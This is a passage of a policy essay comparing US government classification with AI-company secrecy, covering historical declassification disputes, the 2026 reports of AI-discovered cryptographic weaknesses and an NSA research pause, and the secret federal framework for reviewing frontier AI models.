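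The total budget of the American intelligence agencies is a clearer case, because officials changed their minds in public. A Senate committee concluded in 1976 that publishing the figure would not damage national security. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, published it in 1997 under pressure from a lawsuit, and again in 1998. In 1999 his office refused, and he swore that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, because other governments could work out from changes in the budget how the United States rated its own intelligence programmes. A court accepted this despite the two earlier releases. The government started publishing the total again in 2007.

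Aftergood (2013), in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*, attributes the final change to bureaucratic self-interest. The 9/11 Commission had recommended publication mainly to give the executive branch better control of its agencies, not for the sake of openness. Aftergood was not neutral, since he had brought the lawsuits himself. But Tenet's argument implied that publishing the 1997 and 1998 figures had already done damage, which he did not specify.

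Some secrecy is merely careless. In a 2004 report, a Senate committee blacked out the price Iraqi agents had agreed to pay for aluminium tubes, but printed it nine pages later as $17.50 each.

### What happened when other people reviewed the decision

The agency that classified a document normally also decides whether to keep it secret. Aftergood (2021), in *Secrecy in U.S. National Security*, argues that this arrangement is a better target for reform than "overclassification", which everyone opposes in general even though almost every particular decision to classify has a defender.

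The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, created in 1995, is the main exception. People can appeal to it when an agency refuses their request to declassify a document. Its members are senior officials from bodies such as the Defense, State and Justice Departments and the National Archives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Government Secrecy* (2009) reports that the panel had consistently overturned classification in most of the documents it reviewed.

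This is striking because the panel's members hold security clearances, read the full text and mostly work for departments that classify information themselves. Evidently the agencies' decisions often looked wrong to people who shared their values but had nothing to lose if the information was released.

The panel's record does not mean that agencies wrongly classify most of their documents. People appeal when they suspect an agency has no good reason for secrecy, so documents with an obvious reason, such as missile plans, are not appealed. Appeals also come years after the original decision, when the danger may have passed, and the panel often releases only part of a document.

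Senior officials have nevertheless given similar estimates for classified information as a whole. In 2004 the Pentagon's intelligence chief, Carol Haave, said that as much as 50% of defence information could be overclassified, according to *If in Doubt, Classify* (Aftergood, 2008). William Leonard, then head of ISOO, put the share at more than half. Both figures were guesses, but the officials had reason to guess low.

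#### The bird flu papers

Reviewers changed their minds much faster about two scientific papers in 2012. Teams led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

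The research was not classified, so the government could only ask. The board met again in March 2012 to examine revised papers and hear new information, including Fouchier's clarification that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Scientists argued that the details would help countries spot dangerous mutations in wild birds, and officials had not found a practical way to share them only with people who needed them. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

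The board's request fits the pattern of hazard control. Its members stated the harm they feared, asked the journals to withhold only the part that could cause it, and dropped the request when they no longer thought it justified. Many scientists objected to the restriction, so avoiding criticism would have been a reason not to make the request.

The reversal doesn't prove the original request was a mistake. Six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, and nobody can take back a method once it is published. The system for restricted sharing also failed, which matters for anyone who hopes to show dangerous findings only to trusted readers. With a workable system, the board might have kept the details back for longer.

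### What classifiers could not know

Officials have to decide what to classify before they know which secrets will turn out to be harmless. Suppose an official has 100 documents, of which five would help an enemy, and cannot tell which five. Suppose also that hiding a harmless document does one unit of damage and releasing a harmful one does 50. Releasing everything then does 250 units of damage (5 × 50), and classifying everything does 95. An honest official will therefore classify all 100 documents, and historians will later find that 95 of them contained nothing dangerous.

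So a large share of harmless files in an archive does not show bad faith. Aldisert also allowed for small details that become useful in combination, as Google did when it withheld information about its computing power. But uncertainty is a much better excuse for the first decision to keep a file secret than for refusing to reconsider it. The five dangerous documents usually become less dangerous with time, and a reviewer who reads all 100 can often find them. Uncertainty also does not excuse Haywood, who had no doubt about whether his documents would help an enemy.

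The official's own incentives also distort the calculation. The commission on the 11 September attacks found that agency staff risked criminal, civil and disciplinary penalties for sharing too much information and got little reward for sharing it. An official facing those incentives will act as if a harmful release were far more than 50 times worse, and will classify documents that the country would be better off releasing.

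Famous cases also make government secrecy look worse than it is, much as leaks do for company secrecy. Under an order that Clinton signed in 1995, agencies declassified about 400 million pages in two years, but people mostly remember the pages that contained a scandal. If the *Reynolds* report had contained a circuit diagram of the secret equipment, Loether would have had no case and few people would know her name.

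Reviewing the rules gives a fairer picture of government secrecy than studying the scandals. In 1995 the Department of Energy asked 50 experts to review its classification guides, which list what staff must keep secret. After a year spent on thousands of topics, with comments from the public, the experts concluded that hundreds of categories no longer needed protection, and they recommended tighter protection for some of the rest. By 1999 the department had declassified about 70 categories. Because the experts judged whether each secret was still needed, not why officials had first imposed it, their findings are better evidence of how long secrecy outlasts its purpose than of how often that purpose was bad.

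## The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and kept the details from the public. Historians may one day read the files, as Judith Loether read the Air Force's accident report. Until then, outsiders can judge the secrecy only from what companies, officials and unnamed sources have revealed, which is enough to apply several of the six tests.

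Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Most of it relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, so a faster solution weakens every system that depends on the same problem. Engineers then have to replace the method everywhere, which takes years. Governments and companies had already started replacing the most common methods, because a large quantum computer could solve the problems behind them. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, rely on different problems, and the US standards agency NIST has published standards for them.

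### What officials and the companies announced

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, joined the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in warning that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA also told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported the change.

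The companies behind the discoveries identified themselves three days later, in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on its website. They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had "promptly reported" them to the government. They said they had also consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their strongest models. They would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

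### What unnamed sources added

None of these announcements mentioned a government request to stop the research. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

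In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the labs and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Google had also reported progress, though less than the other two. The labs had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei wrote that this progress alarmed the NSA and that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. He could not establish whether every lab had paused.

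Reuters went further, in a story that ran as The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Its two sources said that all three companies had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. They also described rules that the NSA was considering:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
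- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding.

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

The reports of a pause deserve some confidence, because three news organisations published them and Sam Altman came close to confirming that the government was in control. He told a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government had rightly decided it should determine "who sees what when". The explanation that officials feared Chinese theft has much weaker support, since it rests on one reporter's account of what unnamed officials thought. Faisal's summary of the New York Times report gives a broader reason, that AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet. No agency has given either explanation on the record.

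### A comparison from the same month

On 30 November, two days before the official warning, Anthropic published other AI-assisted results about cryptography. They concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. Two weeks earlier, the company had given them to outside cryptographers in the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). According to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026), its 21 members advise researchers on how to disclose advances and warn the people they affect.

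Anthropic's most prominent lattice result was a new theoretical attack that would need a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judged that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond anyone's reach. CIRG advised people to keep moving to the new standards and choose the highest security level they could.

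Anthropic published the finding that endangered nobody and withheld the one that might endanger people. A company trying to prevent harm would make that choice, but a company guarding commercial secrets would have no clear reason to treat the two differently, because both could show rivals something about how well its models do mathematics. A company that only wanted attention would have announced the more alarming discovery, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept quiet about theirs for months.

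But having two discoveries in circulation confused people. When the agencies mentioned unspecified discoveries on 2 December, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to the lattice papers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) was more cautious, noting that the NSA had referred to several companies and had left its lattice-based standards unchanged. Until the companies said on 5 December that the two sets of findings were unrelated, an operator could reasonably have suspected that the government was warning about the very standards it wanted everyone to adopt. One more sentence on 2 December, saying the findings were unrelated, would have prevented that and told an attacker little.

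### Running the tests on what they withheld

By 5 December the public knew that the weaknesses existed, that they lay in the mathematics, that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that officials saw no immediate danger. The companies and the government had not named the affected algorithms, described the methods or said when the weaknesses were discovered. In the table, "passed" means the result fits at least one of the three more respectable purposes of secrecy.

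| Test | Affected algorithms | Methods | Discovery dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-knowledge | Unclear: outsiders have a shortlist but no confirmation | Cannot yet be run | Unclear: reporters have given a season and some months |
| Confidential-reviewer | Passed | Probably passed | No reviewer has reported on them |
| Bad-news | No sign of bias | Does not apply | Needs more cases |
| Partial-release | Mostly passed | Passed | Failed |
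| Expiry | Should end when most systems have changed | May take decades | Should end soon |
| Changed-threat | Cannot yet be run | Cannot yet be run | Cannot yet be run |

#### The affected algorithms

An attacker already has a good idea of which algorithms to suspect. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed, and advised organisations to treat every system built on two families of methods, RSA and elliptic curves, as potentially vulnerable. These families protect web traffic, online banking and card payments (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The NSA also told operators to find and remove several common methods, but it did not say that anyone had broken them, and it suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change.

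Official confirmation would still help an attacker decide where to use computing power and a defender with a small staff decide what to replace first. Withholding the name probably hurts the defender less than the attacker, because the safe advice is to replace all the old methods anyway.

The confidential-reviewer test gives a fairly clear result here. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned algorithms in use but posed no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". As the test requires, he gave a judgement without revealing the details. He vouched for the discovery but did not say whether the companies had handled it well.

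A company with any of the three respectable purposes could brief an allied government and an American internet firm. To tell hazard control from counterintelligence, an outsider would need to know whether the company also briefed defenders in less friendly countries. A programmer in such a country who maintains widely used encryption software needs to know which algorithm is weak as much as Cloudflare does. A company controlling a hazard would want to find a way to tell that programmer, while one guarding against foreign states would not.

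#### The methods

Withholding the methods is easiest to justify, because they are the part that would let someone carry out an attack. The companies disclosed the problem and its remedy without revealing the methods, so they passed the partial-release test.

A commercial motive may still have contributed. "Methods" could mean the mathematics of the weaknesses or how the researchers got a model to find them, and neither company has said which it meant. Rivals would like to know the research technique, since it might work on other hard problems. If the companies someday publish the mathematics but keep the technique secret, a commercial motive would be the natural explanation.

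This secrecy could reasonably last a long time. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A diplomatic message that a foreign service recorded in 2026 will still be encrypted with the old method in 2036, even if the sender has since upgraded, so publishing the mathematics then could expose it. A weakness that affected only digital signatures would become safe to publish much sooner, because a forger gains nothing from it once everyone has stopped accepting signatures of the old type.

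#### The dates

The phrase "exact discovery timelines" could cover both how long the search took and when each step happened. The length of the search might help a criminal, but the calendar dates would not. If a model found a weakness in two days, someone with a rented model might try to repeat the work, but if it took months on a lab's largest machines, few criminals would bother.

A foreign intelligence service could do more with the calendar date. It could work out which generation of model the lab was testing and estimate when its own country's models would reach the same level. It could also search messages it had already intercepted from that week. This advantage is shrinking, since Axios has already reported that the private talks began in the summer. A rival lab could also use the date to judge how strong a competitor's unreleased model had been, which is a minor commercial reason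 for keeping quiet.

A citizen who wants to know whether the companies reported promptly needs only the number of days between the discovery and the report. Suppose a lab confirmed a weakness on a Monday and told the government that Friday. It could publish "four days" without revealing the month, the model or the effort involved. A 60-day gap would be just as safe to publish. The companies described their own reporting as prompt but gave no figure. None of the three respectable purposes explains why they left it out.

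Milgrom's reasoning suggests that a company with a short interval would publish it, so a suspicious reader will assume that the gap was long. But the companies issued a joint statement, and if one had reported in days and the other in weeks, the faster one may have agreed to omit both figures to avoid embarrassing the slower. Officials, who helped decide what to disclose, may also have asked the companies to leave the interval out. Or the interval may be hard to define, since a researcher may suspect a weakness in one week and confirm it a month later. A lab might not know which day to count from, although it could give both.

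So the missing interval is some evidence, though not strong, that somebody wanted to avoid scrutiny, and it does not show who. The labs' test records and the reports the government received presumably carry dates. An auditor bound to secrecy about everything else could quickly settle the question by comparing those dates and publishing two numbers.

The government's timing also needs explaining. If the talks did begin in the summer, at least ten weeks passed before the public warning, although the early talks may have been about general progress rather than these particular weaknesses. VandeHei wrote that the NSA issued the warning sooner than the companies had expected, which counts in the agency's favour. The public would still want to know when officials learned enough to warn them.

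### Keeping quiet about the pause

Neither company said in the joint statement that it had paused anything. If the reports are right, the pause is a fourth item that the companies and the NSA withheld, and avoiding scrutiny is a more plausible motive for withholding it than for withholding the other three.

Knowing about the pause would not help a criminal attack anything. A foreign service would learn that the NSA took the research seriously, which the warning of 2 December showed anyway. Citizens would learn that an intelligence agency can stop private research by asking, without a published order that anyone could challenge. The companies might also have wanted to keep investors from hearing that a promising line of work had stopped.

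Officials may have had a defensible reason to keep the pause secret before 2 December. Foreign labs would have learned from it that there was something to find, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. That reason no longer applied once the agencies announced the discoveries. The companies wrote their statement three days later, after the New York Times had published its report, and still did not mention the pause.

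### Tests that must wait

If researchers elsewhere publish the same weaknesses, the prior-knowledge test can be applied to the algorithms and methods. Confirming the weaknesses would then give attackers very little, so concern about misuse would no longer explain any continued refusal by the companies to say whether these were the ones they had found.

The expiry test has a rough timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order from June requires organisations to move the most important systems by 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures. Secrecy about the names of the algorithms should loosen around then. The dates should come out well before that, because they reveal so little about the weaknesses.

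Applying the bad-news test to the dates will require several more discoveries. If labs announce the interval only when it is short, it will be hard to find an innocent explanation.

A lawsuit or congressional inquiry into slow reporting would make the changed-threat test possible. If the companies then became more guarded about the dates, they would be reacting to the inquiry. Evidence that China already had the methods would weaken the case for requiring clearances, but not the case for stopping criminals from getting help from commercial models.

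### Should the research have continued?

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped lay the foundations of modern cryptography, argues against slowing cryptographic research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time, and she welcomes closer coordination between the labs and national security agencies. She does not extend that caution to making the discoveries. People trust a cryptographic method because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. She also argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few labs, so stopping legitimate research does not stop adversaries.

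Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a stake in public confidence in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quoted her argument in their statement, also have an interest because they want to keep doing the research. They defended the work in public after reportedly halting it in private, which is a little odd. They may have been politely telling the NSA that they disagreed.

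The NSA has not published its case for restriction, but the facts suggest a reasonable one. An attacker can use a new method immediately, whereas defenders need years to replace the old cryptography, and they can never protect messages that foreign services have already recorded. The labs are also poor places to keep such a secret if their security is as weak as Delaney and Acharya's examples indicate, and not doing the research would avoid the risk of theft.

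The value of a pause in the United States depends largely on how soon a foreign lab would find the same weaknesses unaided. Suppose the world needs four years to replace the old methods. If a foreign lab would succeed in six months, even a perfectly effective pause would protect systems that still use the old methods for only six months. If it would need five years, the pause would cover the whole period. Two American labs found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, and a third was making progress, so the ability seems to come with strong general-purpose models. That favours Goldwasser, although these three labs have better models than most, so their success does not show how soon others will catch up.

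A pause cannot remove the weaknesses that the labs have already found, which they must guard in any case. It only prevents further discoveries, including flaws in the new standards that everyone is now adopting. Anthropic's lattice results gave CIRG grounds to recommend stronger settings and a wider variety of standards while many organisations still had time to act. The case for a total pause is therefore strongest for research on the old methods, which defenders are already replacing, and much weaker for research on their replacements.

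A requirement to show findings to the NSA first raises a separate problem, because the agency also breaks codes. It could use a new weakness to read foreign messages, and might be tempted to delay a public warning while it did. In this case the agency did warn people. Such a rule would be safer if it also set a deadline for telling defenders and let someone outside the agency check that officials had met it.

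The proposed rules quickly drew opposition. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large technology companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) took its headline from one objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

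#### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA has tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. It had the field largely to itself until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful new methods. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, but withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise with academics. The American Council on Education convened a study group in 1980, and in 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

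Some researchers sent in their papers during the 1980s, and the agency objected to few of them. The arrangement never had legal force, and it mattered less as the field grew and spread to other countries and private companies. Attempts in the 1990s to control the export of encryption software also failed, as Reuters noted.

Under the old arrangement, the agency reviewed finished papers and the authors decided what to publish. The rules Reuters describes would apply earlier, governing who may do the research and who sees the results first. They might also be easier to apply. In 1980 the NSA had to persuade academics at many universities, who built their careers on publishing and lost little by ignoring it. In 2026, if the reports are right, it had to persuade three companies, and all of them stopped.

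## How closely company secrecy resembles classification

According to Reuters, the NSA is considering a rule that would require some employees of private AI companies to get security clearances. The labs already work in some ways like secret government programmes. OpenAI restricts who may discuss certain projects, and Anthropic requires a second person's approval before an employee can use model weights. But these are only methods, and comparing company secrecy with classification also means looking at who decides what is secret, on what grounds, and who can overrule them.

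| Feature | Classification | Company secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The President and officials with written authority, who must train for it every year | Managers, usually without special training |
| Standard | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can describe the damage | No general standard for the decision; trade secret law asks only whether the information is valuable and guarded |
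| When in doubt | Leave it unclassified | Keep it inside the company |
| Who may see it | People with a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | Anyone the company chooses, under contract |
| Penalties for disclosure | Loss of clearance, dismissal, prosecution | Dismissal, a lawsuit, sometimes prosecution for theft |
| Duration | Normally up to 10 or 25 years, with exemptions | No limit |
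| Appeal | Cleared staff and the public can challenge a decision | No general right of appeal |
| Outside oversight | A supervisory office, Congress, the courts | Regulators, for particular documents; courts, during a lawsuit |
| Forbidden purposes | Hiding wrongdoing, preventing embarrassment, restraining competition | No general ban, though fraud law forbids some concealment |

### Comparing the rules

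AI companies and governments restrict information in much the same way. For its most sensitive work, the government can set up a special access programme, which admits fewer people than a clearance alone would. Normally only a few senior officials can create one, and they must review it every year. A lab can get a similar result without anyone's permission by restricting access to a shared folder.

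A company document stays internal by default until someone senior approves its release, as at Google DeepMind, whereas a government official in serious doubt about whether to classify a document must leave it unclassified.

Obama also required officials to mark each classified document with who classified it, a short reason, when it should become public and which passages are secret. If only a small part is secret, officials should move it to a separate annex where practicable. The rules therefore already include the partial-release and expiry tests, though officials don't always follow them. The closest equivalent for AI labs is in California, where a developer must describe what it has cut from a safety report and why.

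The classification rule on combining facts is also stricter than Google's argument to the transparency index. Officials may classify a collection of harmless facts only if together they reveal something more that meets the standard for classification. Somebody must therefore be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and Google did not describe any.

Company secrecy has a stricter rule than classification for information that becomes known. A trade secret loses its legal protection once competitors generally know it, whereas a leak does not automatically end classification, so officials can keep treating a fact as secret even after newspapers have widely reported it.

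The state can punish people more severely for revealing secrets than a company can. Under the Espionage Act, someone who deliberately gives national defence secrets to a reporter can face up to ten years in prison, even if they meant to inform the public. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets carries the same maximum, but applies only if the person intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. A lab employee who tells a reporter about an alarming test result is therefore much less likely to be prosecuted, though the company can still dismiss or sue them.

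Someone inside the government who thinks a document is wrongly classified can challenge the classification, and agencies may not retaliate. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a classified document and appeal a refusal to the interagency panel, which has overturned many decisions. The panel's independence is limited because its members work for the executive branch, it exists to advise the President, and the President can overrule it. It resembles a committee of a company's board, except that outsiders can appeal to it.

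The government must preserve historically valuable files. Judith Loether could read the report on her father's death because the Air Force still had it half a century later. A lab, by contrast, can lawfully delete most of its internal documents unless a lawsuit or regulation requires it to keep them. California makes developers keep unredacted safety reports, but only for five years.

### Purposes that officials may not use

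Obama barred officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. The White House's 1982 order on classification contained the same bans. The nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* repeat them, and add that officials may not withhold information that bears solely on the environment or on public or workers' health and safety. Colonel Haywood's 1947 instruction to classify documents because they might cause lawsuits would break these rules today.

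Officials may classify information for counterintelligence or to control hazards, but not to protect commercial secrets or avoid scrutiny. Suppose the Defense Department pays a lab to develop a training method. If a foreign army could use the method to build better weapons, an official may classify the document describing it. The official may not classify the same document if the only harm is that another American lab would catch up.

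A comparison with government classification helps a lab defend its secrecy only where the lab is keeping information from foreign states or from people who would use it to do harm.

Companies shouldn't necessarily face the same bans, though. A government acts for the public and can imprison people who talk, so it should not use secrecy to favour one firm over another. Private firms are supposed to compete, and the law protects their trade secrets partly to encourage invention. The ban on using secrecy to prevent embarrassment is easier to apply to companies, because trade secret law was not designed to help firms hide their failures. Yet outside California's safety reports, a lab that withholds a result only because it is bad usually breaks no rule.

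One could reply that the government's bans hardly work either. They forbid classifying information for certain motives, such as avoiding embarrassment, but an official with that motive can usually cite some damage to national security instead. Judges tend to defer to such claims, as they did in *Reynolds*. The bans were already more than twenty years old when senior officials gave their high estimates of overclassification in 2004.

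But even a weak ban has some effect. Officials must give a permissible reason, which later readers can compare with the document's contents. A colleague who objects can point to a rule. A memorandum like Haywood's would now be evidence of misconduct, which should discourage people from writing or obeying one. At a company, a similar memorandum might embarrass its author without breaking any law.

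### Laws that reach private work

Officials normally cannot classify private work, but two older laws let them impose secrecy on it.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office withholds a patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret if the head of a defence or other designated agency thinks that publishing it would harm national security. George Davida received such an order for his cipher device in 1978. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and seek compensation, but they risk up to two years in prison if they disclose the invention. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

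This law covers few of the labs' most valuable secrets, because it applies only when someone files a patent application, and a lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files one. The law mostly stops inventors from publishing, and the labs do not want to publish their methods anyway.

The Atomic Energy Act reaches further into private work but covers a much narrower subject. Under it, the Department of Energy can classify privately generated information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them. If a lab's model found a better way to enrich uranium, the department could classify the result even if the work had no public funding.

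The Department of Energy would have to follow a demanding procedure to classify private information, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, and must do it in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, though the notice need not reveal any details. When classifying new nuclear information, officials must consider whether experts already know it, whether it would help terrorists or hostile states and whether publication would benefit the public. They presume that mathematics and other basic science are unclassified.

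The public would therefore learn that the department had classified someone's private work. When the NSA reportedly asked three companies to pause their cryptography research, the public found out only because unnamed people told reporters.

### Classified tests for commercial models

Neither law was written for a commercial AI model that is good at hacking. In May 2026 the government dealt with such models by agreement. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, examine their models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, officials were not blocking releases at that stage.

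On 2 June, President Trump gave the intelligence agencies a larger part in assessing AI models. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

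Trump also ordered a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials then choose those partners together. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Developers can decline the program but not the label, according to Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank (Breaking Defense, 2026). A developer that disputes the label can examine the test behind it only if officials choose to share the test.

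The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that officials could ask participating companies probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI tell the public least about these subjects. Their willingness to take part would suggest that their secrecy is not mainly aimed at the government.

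Passing the confidential-reviewer test also requires that the reviewer be free to report a judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, including those that made the model look dangerous. In the United States, publication seems to be becoming more restricted. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had restrained CAISI, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that they had told it to stop publishing its test findings. Budd asked them to let publication continue where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's. Withholding findings of that kind does not protect American trade secrets.

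### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the order's 1 August deadline and went over it with leading AI companies at the White House three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would share the details only with participating companies. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open ones. According to a source in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

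Nolan also described how companies would handle models during the review, which sounds much like how classified material is handled. Companies would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit their own employees' use of it. The government would therefore influence which of a private company's employees could use its own product.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*), the signatories accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and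 operational details. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them, because smaller and open-source developers would not know the rules.

If secrecy does have that effect, officials have not necessarily broken Obama's ban on classifying information *in order to* restrain competition. A rule can favour large companies without anybody intending it.

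On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It then sued, and Allen (2026) explains why in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

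On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government withheld under three of the Act's exemptions. These cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The government did not cite the exemption for trade secrets, so by its own account it was not protecting the companies' commercial information.

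The framework is said to be classified, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that this exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. Everyone at the White House meeting may have been cleared to see the framework. If not, officials presumably described it without its classified parts, and could give the public the same description. They may also have classified it only after Protect Democracy's request arrived, which Obama allowed only document by document and under the direction of a senior official.

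The exemption for deliberations fits drafts and advice better than a finished framework. Withholding the entire document is even harder to defend, because Trump's published order already set out the 30-day window and the NSA director's role, and a document that implements the order presumably repeats some of this. The framework therefore fails the partial-release test, at least until a judge has examined the claims.

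### Models the government has held back

VandeHei also reported in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He did not name the models, the companies or the legal power that officials used. If the report is right, the review is less voluntary in practice than the order suggests.

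The companies may simply have agreed. Officials could also have used export controls, as they did in June against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, that directive barred every foreign national from the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. People learned about the directive when the models disappeared, but customers would not notice if officials stopped a model before its release.

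VandeHei could not establish why the administration keeps this part of its work quiet, and called the government's approach to the encryption problem smart and proactive. Someone who supports the reviews may still want to know that they happen.

#### The government's reasons

The stated purpose of Trump's order is to protect American systems and stop adversaries from stealing American technology. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models", but would not name the companies taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

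The best argument for hiding the tests is that an adversary who knew what officials check would also know what they miss. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* makes this case and notes that the administration has not made it in public. This argument justifies withholding the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, since a developer could train a model to score just below it, but not the name of the agency that runs the review, the timetable or a developer's means of objecting.

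A commentator at Semafor suggested that the framework's real purpose was to give the government an early look at AI abilities it could use for cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a plausible intelligence reason for secrecy, but if it is the true one, the public should not mistake the reviews for safety certification. The same commentator suspected that officials had little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In that case the secrecy would mostly spare the government embarrassment, which is not a permitted reason to classify information.

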